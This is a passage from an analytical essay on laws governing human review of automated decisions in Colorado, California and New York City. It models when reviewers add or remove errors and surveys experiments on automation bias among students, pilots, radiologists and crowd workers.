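The October draft also addressed circumstances that would count against the employer, such as internal guidance telling staff to treat the output as authoritative, or a tool that drew on data the decision-maker could not reasonably review or reproduce. A manager who cannot examine the data behind a score will struggle to show that her own analysis covered the same information.

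In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews each candidate's work samples, interviews them and looks at their AI score. The presumption applies because she saw the score while deciding, but she can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". Interview notes and comments on the work samples would presumably count as evidence. She would have no such evidence if she hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

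Many employers fall between these two cases. Barnes & Thornburg describe an employer that receives several hundred applications, has software rank them and mainly interviews the top candidates. Even if the manager has excellent evidence about the people she interviewed, she has none about the applicants whose files she never opened. Colorado's rules cover this situation because the presumption also applies to outputs that narrow the information a decision-maker considers.

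National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that the October draft applied the presumption even to a tool that only sorted applicants from strongest to weakest, without showing any numbers.

Colorado's AI law has an exception in practice for employers that can prove thorough human review, because the law then doesn't cover the AI system's output. The requirements for notice and an explanation no longer apply, nor does the right to a second look. *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, concludes that the state has "no categorical human-review exception", which is true when the review is a formality.

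The employer must give notice before it uses the tool, when it cannot know how carefully each manager will review its output, so its safest course is to notify every applicant.

The evidence also concerns the manager's work, not the tool's performance. An employer could prove that its managers spent an hour on every file without knowing how often the software is wrong or whom it is wrong about. Whether rules of this kind improve review is a separate question that requires trials of different review methods.

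### Human review on request

If a covered tool contributed to a refusal, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can then ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The company must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, according to the rules as quoted by Staney.

The law requires the reviewer to be trained, to have the authority to change the decision, and to consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must also understand the output's main factors and limitations, and must not default to the output. These standards are demanding, but they apply only after someone has been refused and has asked for a review. In Lund's story, they cover the appeal but not the caseworker's initial decision.

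Companies must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The October draft lists factors for judging this, including the severity of the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost and the size of the company. It presumes that review is reasonable when a refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as food, shelter or required medical care. That presumption would not cover most rejected job applicants. A company that declines to review a case must support its decision with specific evidence, according to the National Law Review (2026).

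A review on request can correct one person's case, but the statute does not require the company to count how many refusals its reviewers reverse or to look for a pattern. If a Colorado lender's model kept wrongly refusing applicants because of holiday pay, reviewers could correct the refusals one at a time for years without anyone examining the model.

### When Colorado's rules take effect

Colorado's ADMT Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it is unclear when the state will begin enforcing it. On 3 December 2026, Staney reported that the rules were not yet final. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) lists the remaining steps: the Attorney General issues a formal opinion, the department files it with the rules, and the rules become final 20 days after publication.

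The AI company xAI has also challenged the law in federal court. It had until 17 December, 28 days after the adoption of the final rules, to ask the court to block the law. Under a court order, the Attorney General cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Moore & Van Allen cautioned that xAI might not make the request.

Only the Attorney General can enforce the new law. If a company can still fix a violation, it has 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A rejected applicant cannot sue under the new law but keeps any existing rights under discrimination law.

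### California's human involvement test

California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. The act's regulations cover technology that processes personal information to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, the same day Colorado's law takes effect.

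*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a business "substantially replaces" human decision-making if it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

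Most of this resembles the evidence an employer needs to rebut Colorado's presumption that a score the manager saw affected the decision. California has no such presumption, so a business that believes its managers pass the test can treat its software as outside the rules from the start.

If the hiring manager with the work samples and interviews understands the score, considers it with everything else and can overrule it, her employer is not using automated decision-making technology as California defines it. The employer therefore doesn't have to notify applicants about the tool or let them opt out of it. The employer of the manager who hires the top name on the list has to do both, unless an exception applies. An employer can be exempt from offering the opt-out if the tool solely assesses applicants' ability to do the job and works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

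The test also affects the duty to assess. Argento (2025), in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations On Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*, advises employers that they must carry out detailed risk assessments if they use automated decisionmaking technology for employment decisions without meaningful human involvement, so having that involvement removes this reason for an assessment.

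The regulations separately require a risk assessment for several uses of personal information. A business needs one if it sells personal information or, with some exceptions for routine personnel work, processes sensitive information such as health data. It also needs one if it uses automated processing to infer traits such as a worker's ability or reliability from systematic observation. Software that logs keystrokes to rate employees would therefore need an assessment even if a manager carefully reviewed every rating, while software that scores ordinary CVs might not if managers reviewed the scores with the same care.

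Many organisations fall outside California's rules for reasons unrelated to human review. The state's privacy law covers only for-profit businesses that meet a revenue or data threshold, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue. Its list of significant decisions also leaves out public benefits. Colorado's rules have no size threshold and cover non-profit organisations.

### New York City's Local Law 144

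New York City's rules are the narrowest of the four but have been in force longest, so there is evidence about how employers responded. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The law applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

The city's consumer and worker protection department interpreted those words narrowly. The law applies only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. If an employer gives an AI score 30 per cent of the weight and an interview and a work sample 35 per cent each, the law does not cover the tool, even though the score can decide who gets the job when candidates are close.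 The law would cover it if the score had 40 per cent of the weight and the other two had 30 per cent each.

An employer covered by the law must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the tool. This is the only one of the four rules that requires an outside assessment.

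The audit only has to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how highly it scores them. It need not examine whether the scores predict how well people will do the job or how recruiters use them, and the law sets no pass mark.

Few employers appear to have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

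These numbers do not prove that hundreds of employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters' judgement counts for more than the score. An outsider cannot distinguish either group from employers that ignore the law, so the researchers use the term "null compliance" rather than "violations".

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by New York State's comptroller, examined how New York City enforces the law. The city department responsible relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, so the shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply.

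### Arguments over narrow triggers

Businesses want narrow triggers for the duty to assess, partly because so much office work uses software. According to the National Law Review, companies and others objected during California's rulemaking that the draft definition could cover spreadsheets, calculators and tools that merely assist a human decision. The draft had covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by supplying a key factor, but the final regulations do not cover it.

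CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, also asked Colorado to raise its threshold, pointing out that "non-de minimis factor" sets a much lower one than California's wording. It warned that the law's broad, ambiguous language could discourage innovation, disrupt ordinary business and make companies follow different rules in different states. The concern about differing rules has some merit, because a company that hires in both states has to apply two tests to the same manager and the same score.

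The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to the presumption itself in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). It argued that the October draft "conflates correlation with causation" because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons. The more accurate the software, the more often this will happen, so the presumption would fall most heavily on the best tools. The Chamber also feared that employers would see less point in paying for human review if it did not exempt them from the law.

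Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer has the manager's notes, calendar and instructions, which a rejected applicant does not. Careful review also keeps its legal value, as long as the employer records it.

Consumer groups think that even Colorado's approach makes it too easy for deployers to evade responsibility. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay on provisions that could allow this. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

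Legal advice suggests that some employers will at least try to stay outside the law's scope. Law and the Workplace's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) tells them to consider whether to change how they use their tools so that the law does not apply. That could benefit applicants if an employer hides the scores from its managers or gives managers time to read every file. But an employer could also do little more than add a form on which managers tick a box for independent review.

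The critics' strongest evidence comes from New York, where employers decide for themselves whether a tool carries enough weight in a decision for the law to cover it, and outsiders cannot check their judgment. Even honest employers find this weight hard to judge. A manager with automation bias may sincerely believe that she gave the score little thought. Testing might reveal her mistake, but if the law requires testing only for tools that carry enough weight, her belief can lead the employer to skip the test.

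| Rule | Trigger | What human review changes | Duty to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, M-25-21 | Output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects | Nothing by itself; the system falls outside only if the output carries little weight | Testing, impact assessment and review by someone outside the development work |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Output "materially influences" a consequential decision; presumed if the decision-maker saw it | Proof of independent review can take the output outside the law | None; the 2024 act's impact assessments never took effect |
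| California, privacy regulations | Technology "replaces or substantially replaces" human decision-making | Review that meets the three-part test takes the tool outside the rules on automated decisions | Risk assessment; some uses of personal data need one even with full human involvement |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Output "substantially assists or replaces" discretion in hiring or promotion | The tool falls outside if the output neither outweighs every other criterion nor overrides human judgement | Yearly bias audit by an independent auditor |

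## The argument over review as a substitute for assessment, and its arithmetic

California's rules can exempt an employer from a risk assessment if its managers properly weigh the software's scores against other evidence. That makes sense only if a good reviewer does the job the assessment would have done. Many policymakers seem to assume so. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. The drafters rarely cited evidence that people could do what the policies required.

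Some officials come close to saying that the reviewer makes the system safe. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Its human services department expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects", reasoning that staff were willing to use their discretion.

### What a reviewer can offer

The simplest argument for relying on the reviewer is cost. An assessment needs specialists and data, which a small town hall may not have, whereas a caseworker has to sign the decision letter anyway. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a study of the American food benefit programme, assumes that an experienced reviewer costs $40 an hour and needs five minutes to check one flagged problem. If checking a refusal cost the same, a small agency could check 200 a year for less than $700, and an assessment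 would almost certainly cost more.

Reviewing 10,000 refusals costs about $33,000 every year. An agency does most of an assessment once but pays for review on every file, so the argument from cost gets weaker as the caseload grows. Even for the small agency, cost is a reason to keep the assessment short, or to borrow one from a larger agency with the same software and similar applicants, but it is not evidence that the software is accurate.

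A better argument is that people can deal with cases nobody planned for, and no assessor could list every such case in advance. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives the example of software that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is usually right, but it is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. Lund's holiday pay is a similar case.

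But the reviewer has to notice that the case is unusual and know the facts that make it unusual. Discretion is also a poor remedy for mistakes in ordinary cases. If the software misreads every payslip that includes overtime, an agency would do better to fix the software than to hope that every caseworker catches the error every time.

A human reviewer can also answer for the decision. A caseworker can explain a refusal to the person who received it, and that person can dispute the explanation. Software often can't supply a satisfying reason. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play, including justification, accountability, protecting people's dignity, slowing the process down and preserving jobs. Several of these have little to do with accuracy. An agency may have good reason to keep a caseworker to protect applicants' dignity, but it can't cite the caseworker's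 presence as proof that it makes fewer mistakes.

Crootof and colleagues use a case from Michigan as an example of human reviewers correcting errors. An automated system there accused people of unemployment fraud, and an audit found that 93 per cent of its fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewer took part. The gap suggests that reviewers helped, but it does not show how many errors they caught, because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. The 44 per cent figure also shows that a system can have an unacceptable error rate even with human review.

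### Green's case against relying on review

Green argues that people can't reliably provide the protection that oversight policies promise, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe.

The claim about people draws on research published before 2022. In those studies, people often followed wrong recommendations and overrode right ones. Explanations did not make them better at telling the two apart, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. The findings were less settled than Green suggests in his summary. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the results as mixed, and Green mentions an evaluation in which Allegheny County staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He leaves open how effective oversight could become.

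An unreliable reviewer may also be better than none. A caseworker who catches only two of every five wrong refusals is not a dependable safeguard, but two people get rent money they would otherwise have been denied.

Green is also pessimistic because agencies usually buy software in the belief that it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. He considers judging a prediction harder than making one. This argument is persuasive when the reviewer and the software have the same information, but less so when the reviewer knows more. Lund's caseworker could have outdone the software without great skill if he had seen her payslip.

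A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case offers a test of the claim about flawed systems looking safe. It concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because courts have no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and its errors matter if it does. I think he is right about the logic of the ruling, though one judgment can't show how often officials elsewhere stop questioning a system once someone reviews its outputs.

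Part of Green's argument holds even if reviewers are excellent. A perfect reviewer of a facial recognition system would make sure that the police stopped only the people they were looking for, but that would not satisfy someone who objects to the police scanning crowds at all. An officer who can reject a match still has no power to decide whether the force should own the system. Whether a use is unjust is a political question that an agency has to consider before anyone starts reviewing individual cases.

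### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on accidents to describe a problem with the argument that a reviewer answers for the result. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core. The operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core then melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

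Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They stalled the plane, which fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on that plane.

These operators made mistakes, and Elish does not deny it. She wrote about public blame in the United States, not legal liability, and chose the accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. She also gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had already traced the fault by the time the story broke.

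Blame for an office decision can shift to the person who reviewed it, much as it can shift to the human operator after a plane crash. Green recounts that after Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong face match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. If a newspaper reported Lund's story, her agency could likewise point out that a named caseworker had approved the refusal.

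He can fairly answer for whether he read the file, but not for the threshold, the missing payslip or the number of files on his desk, because he chose none of them. His signature on the letter therefore doesn't settle who is responsible for the system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and warns lawmakers against scapegoating. *Humans Outside the Loop* goes further and proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

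### When a reviewer reduces errors

Much of this dispute is about whether a reviewer removes more errors than they add, which depends on three rates. The error rate, e, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. The correction rate, d, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

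The reviewer misses some of the system's errors, which leaves e(1 − d). He also spoils some outputs that were right, which adds (1 − e)f. The final error rate is therefore:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without a reviewer, the error rate would be e. Review lowers it only if the errors removed outnumber the errors added:

ed > (1 − e)f

Suppose Lund's software recommends 10,000 denials, of which 5 per cent, or 500, are wrong and 9,500 are right. A reviewer with a correction rate of 40 per cent corrects 200 of the wrong ones and leaves 300. If his false override rate is 3 per cent, he also grants benefits to 285 people who don't qualify. The agency ends up with 585 errors, compared with 500 without a reviewer.

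With a false override rate of 3 per cent, this reviewer adds more errors than he removes, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one. To reduce the number of errors, he must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, and he is only about 13 times as likely. He would reduce errors if the software were wrong more than about 7 per cent of the time.

The reviewer's task gets harder as the software improves. At an error rate of 1 per cent, he must be more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one for his review to reduce errors. A team that reduced errors with last year's software may therefore add them after an upgrade, even if its members work exactly as before. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a related result with a model of how people take advice. Accepting more of the AI's advice improves the results when the AI is more accurate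 than the person, but can make them worse when the person is more accurate.

### When one error is worse than another

Most people would think it worse to wrongly deny someone rent money than to wrongly grant it, but counting errors treats the two as equal. If a wrongful denial counts five times as much as a wrongful grant, the software's 500 wrongful denials amount to 2,500 units of harm. With the reviewer, the 300 remaining wrongful denials make 1,500 units and the 285 wrongful grants add 285, for a total of 1,785. The reviewer therefore increases the number of errors but reduces the harm by more than a quarter.

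If a wrongful denial counts w times as much as an overpayment, the condition becomes wed > (1 − e)f. For this reviewer, it holds once w is a little over 1.4, so anyone who thinks a wrongful denial is at least one and a half times as bad should want to keep him. Someone whose job is to reduce overpayments might give wrongful denials less weight.

The agency has to choose the weight, because the data can't determine it. It should choose before measuring its reviewers, since afterwards it could pick whichever weight makes them look useful.

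The calculation covers only recommended denials, so it excludes any grants the software wrongly recommends and any people it wrongly leaves out of the queue. It also assumes that each case has two possible outcomes. When staff set an amount of money, a reviewer can change a wrong output without correcting it, by replacing one wrong figure with another.

### Why the override rate says so little

Many agencies know their override rate, the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes, because the case system records it. The reviewer in the example made 200 good changes and 285 bad ones, 485 in all, so his override rate is 4.85 per cent.

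Another reviewer might correct 90 per cent of the wrong outputs and wrongly change 0.37 per cent of the right ones. She makes 450 good changes and about 35 bad ones, so her override rate is also 4.85 per cent. She leaves about 85 errors, compared with his 585, but a manager looking only at the override rate would see no difference between them.

In principle, 485 overrides could leave anywhere from 15 errors, if every change fixes a wrong output, to 985, if every change spoils a right one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) models the same problem formally. The range of possible accuracy is widest when people follow the AI exactly as often as it is right. For software that errs 5 per cent of the time, an override rate of about 5 per cent is therefore the least informative about accuracy, although a manager who knows the error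 rate might be pleased to see it.

Regulators can make this worse. Green notes that European and British guidance treats constant agreement with the software as a sign that the decisions are really automated, which gives agencies a reason to want more overrides. If an agency told its staff to overturn 5 per cent of recommendations and they picked the files at random, they would correct 25 wrong denials and overturn 475 right ones.

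Greater suspicion also leads a reviewer to override more correct outputs. Researchers often use signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from their general tendency to reject advice. In the standard version, if the first reviewer raised his correction rate from 40 to 60 per cent purely by becoming more suspicious, his false override rate would rise from 3 to about 8.5 per cent. He would leave about 1,000 errors, and even with wrongful denials weighted five to one, the harm would be about the same as before.

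| Reviewer | d | f | Override rate | Wrongful denials left | Wrongful grants added | Total errors | Harm at five to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 500 | 0 | 500 | 2,500 |
| The first reviewer | 40% | 3% | 4.85% | 300 | 285 | 585 | 1,785 |
| The same reviewer, more suspicious | 60% | 8.5% | 11.1% | 200 | 808 | 1,008 | 1,808 |
| The more accurate reviewer | 90% | 0.37% | 4.85% | 50 | 35 | 85 | 285 |
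| Random overrides | 5% | 5% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 950 | 2,850 |

The rates in the table are invented, but experimenters have measured real correction rates, and others have collected override rates from courts and agencies. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends evaluating people's responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, for a similar reason. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. A single figure for how much staff trust the software can't measure both.

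### Unequal correction

Reviewers may also correct errors affecting one group more often than those affecting another. Suppose the software wrongly denies 4 per cent of applicants with regular pay and 8 per cent of those whose pay varies from month to month. Caseworkers spot mistakes about regular pay more easily, so they correct 50 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent of mistakes about irregular pay. Ignoring false overrides, the rates of wrongful denial fall to 2 per cent and 5.6 per cent.

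Both groups are better off. But before review, people with irregular pay were twice as likely as the others to be wrongly denied, and now they are 2.8 times as likely. The difference between the groups has shrunk slightly, from 4 percentage points to 3.6. Review has therefore narrowed the gap by one measure and widened it by the other, so an agency and a lawyer for the applicants could truthfully make opposite claims about it. If review corrected fewer than 25 per cent of the wrongful denials among people with irregular pay, the gap would widen on both measures.

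An assessor who tested only the software would see the 4 and the 8 but not how the caseworkers' review changed them. An average correction rate would also hide that change. DWP's fairness study could not have supplied the separate correction rates, because it treated its reviewers' decisions as correct. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the broader point that people using different AI tools can perform equally well overall while making different kinds of error.

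### What the caseload does

The correction rate, treated so far as a fixed property of the reviewer, also depends on how much time he has. A caseworker given 300 files in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each if he takes no breaks. Chohlas-Wood cites a state whose experienced caseworkers needed just under five minutes to check a benefit case for income errors alone, and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check. At five minutes each, 300 files would take 25 hours.

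How far the correction rate falls at 96 seconds cannot be determined from this, but the formula does show how far it can fall before the review becomes worthless. Suppose the first reviewer's correction rate drops from 40 to 10 per cent under pressure while his false override rate stays at 3 per cent. He leaves 450 wrongful denials and adds 285 wrongful grants. Even with wrongful denials counting five times as much as wrongful grants, the total is 2,535 units of harm, which is more than with no reviewer.

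The agency's documents would look the same on the day of 60 files and the day of 300.

### A published result that depends on an assumed correction rate

Chohlas-Wood's SNAP study shows how much these rates matter. From October 2027, American states must pay part of the cost of food benefits if their payment error rate, the money they overpay or underpay as a share of all benefits, is 6 per cent or more. States are therefore looking for cheap ways to catch mistakes before paying benefits.

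The study used federal audit records to simulate a second check by an experienced staff member, after a caseworker has worked out what a household should receive. In one version, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error and the reviewer searches the riskiest. In another, an AI system reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In a combined version, the reviewer takes the flagged cases in order of their risk scores, then moves on to cases without flags.

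Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6 per cent threshold, the combined version brought 26 below it, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined version and risk scores alone worked, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

The factor of seven rests partly on what the reviewers are supposed to catch. The simulation gives them an 80 per cent chance of correcting a real error that the AI has flagged, and a 50 per cent chance of correcting the errors in any part of a file they search without a flag. Neither figure comes from watching reviewers at work. Chohlas-Wood chose them as plausible and then, to his credit, varied them:

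| Assumption changed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Risk scores alone cost about 7 times as much as the combination |
| Unflagged searches succeed 80% of the time instead of 50% | 2.8 times as much |
| Unflagged searches succeed 90% of the time | 2.5 times as much |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors instead of 80% | The combination brings 24 jurisdictions below the threshold instead of 26 |
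| Reviewers correct 100% of flagged errors | The combination brings all 27 below the threshold |

The combination remained cheaper in most places under every assumption, so a state could reasonably take the direction of the result seriously. The size of the saving is less certain, because a state that budgeted for a sevenfold saving might get less than half of it if its reviewers were already good at searching files.

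The simulation has no false override rate. The reviewer spends five minutes on each false flag, dismisses it, and never "corrects" a payment that was right. This omission may not matter much for flagged items. The study assumes that 80 per cent of flags point to real errors, and in every 100 flags the reviewer fixes 64 of the 80 errors. Even if the reviewer wrongly changed half of the 20 correct items, that would add only ten errors. False overrides could do more damage among unflagged cases, most of which are presumably right.

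The study also can't show whether such a system would help someone in Lund's position. Its records cover households that received benefits, and Chohlas-Wood notes that the simulations don't establish whether these tools would reduce wrongful denials.

### What an agency must know before it can credit its reviewers

An agency that wants to count review as a safeguard has to know how often the software is wrong, how often reviewers correct its errors, and how often they wrongly change correct outputs. It needs these figures for the groups most likely to be harmed, measured with reviewers working at their normal pace. It must also decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The agency can't get any of this from a log of overrides, because someone has to determine independently which outputs were correct.

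In some cases nobody can judge whether a reviewer decided correctly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that doing so requires a known correct answer. There is one for whether Lund had undeclared income, but whether an employer shortlisted candidates fairly may depend on the definition of fairness, and the software's provider and the employer may use different ones. An agency can still test its reviewers on factual mistakes, but it shouldn't report the result as a measure of fairness.

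Before an agency adopts a system, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to show by experiment that its staff can oversee the system. None of the policies he surveyed required such a test of people and software together. He does not want a blanket rule for or against human review, and he thinks too much human involvement could worsen routine decisions when the algorithm is trustworthy.

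The formula also settles part of the argument over whether review can substitute for assessment. An agency can't show that review reduces errors without knowing e, the software's own error rate, and measuring that rate is a large part of what a risk assessment is for.

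## Experiments on how people respond to wrong recommendations

Experimenters can measure how many wrong outputs people correct, which a log of overrides can't show. They use cases whose answers they already know, and sometimes give people wrong advice on purpose.

The results vary widely. In one experiment, people obeyed about two thirds of a computer's wrong instructions. In another, untrained volunteers caught roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the false matches that face recognition software had produced. The volunteers probably did better partly because they had to look at the evidence, since nobody had told them the software's answer.

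### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer to help them monitor it. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. The flights contained 100 events that required a response. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

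The aid gave no prompt for six events. Students who had the aid missed 41 per cent of these on average, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Psychologists call such misses omission errors. The aid gave a wrong instruction for six other events, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Following a wrong instruction is called a commission error. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

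Lund's caseworker would have made a commission error if he had seen her payslip and still confirmed the refusal. DWP staff would make an omission error if they overlooked an urgent message because the software had not flagged it.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when it was right about 94 per cent. They still followed it, and those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more of both errors. Caseworkers' doubts about their software, expressed in a survey, are therefore weak evidence that they check it. In a follow-up with 144 students, adding a second person at the screen did not reduce either error.

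The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that people without the aid did better, which fits the events on which the aid failed but not the total in the NASA report. Subtraction shows where the difference came from:

| Events | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|
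| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students got about 11 events right because of the aid and about six wrong because of it. If it had failed on more than about 20 events in 100 and the students had behaved the same way, they would have done better without it. That threshold is rough, because the researchers counted any response to an unannounced event as a catch, even a wrong one, and because students might have stopped relying on a worse aid.

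### Pilots and radiologists

Students taking part for course credit may have had little reason to care, but professional pilots, who should have more skill and better habits, made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

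These pilots knew the right procedure and did not follow it. Reviewers whose training only teaches them what they should do could also fail to do it. The trial does not show how much of the pilots' error was due to automation, because Aviation Today reports no comparison group.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, but less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them.

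Expertise may protect people better against bad advice than against a system's failure to warn them. In one study of pilots, the more experienced ones were more prone to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. An expert can recognise a wrong rating when she looks at the scan, but after years of working with a reliable system she may also stop looking when it raises no alarm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency in both beginners and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

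Under rules such as Colorado's, an employer can cite a manager's expertise as evidence that she reviewed a candidate independently. Expertise makes it more likely that she could have caught an error, but it is much weaker evidence that she was paying attention to the file that contained it.

### Scores for bail and loans

The pilots and the students could have checked a gauge, but a judge can't check a risk score this way because no instrument shows whether a defendant will turn up for trial. Ben Green, who later argued against relying on human oversight, ran two experiments on such scores with Yiling Chen.

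In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. About half the participants also saw a score from a statistical model. The researchers used the model's own mistakes instead of planting errors, and could identify those mistakes because court records showed what each defendant had done after release.

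Green and Chen defined a false positive as a high-risk rating, with 50 per cent as the cut-off, for a defendant who kept to the terms of release. Participants without the score made 177 false positives per 1,000 such defendants, compared with 148 for participants with the score and 101 for the score alone. Participants who saw the score were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the score alone. Only about one participant in four predicted better than the score they had been shown.

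In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen repeated the bail task with 1,156 people and added a loan task with 732. This time each participant judged 40 cases. In the loan task, participants estimated the chance that a borrower would fail to repay, based on profiles from a lending company's records.

The researchers marked each prediction on a scale from 0 to 1:

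score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of bail or the borrower defaulted, and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 50 per cent therefore always scores 0.75. For bail predictions, people working alone averaged 0.750, people who saw the model's prediction averaged 0.774, and the model averaged 0.803. The order was the same for loans.

Unaided participants were thus no more accurate than someone who wrote "50 per cent" for every defendant. About 32 per cent of the defendants in the sample had broken the terms. Someone who knew that and wrote "30 per cent" every time, without reading a profile, would have averaged about 0.78, slightly more than participants who read the profiles with the model's help. On loans, the same method would have scored about 0.81, compared with 0.80 for participants who saw the prediction.

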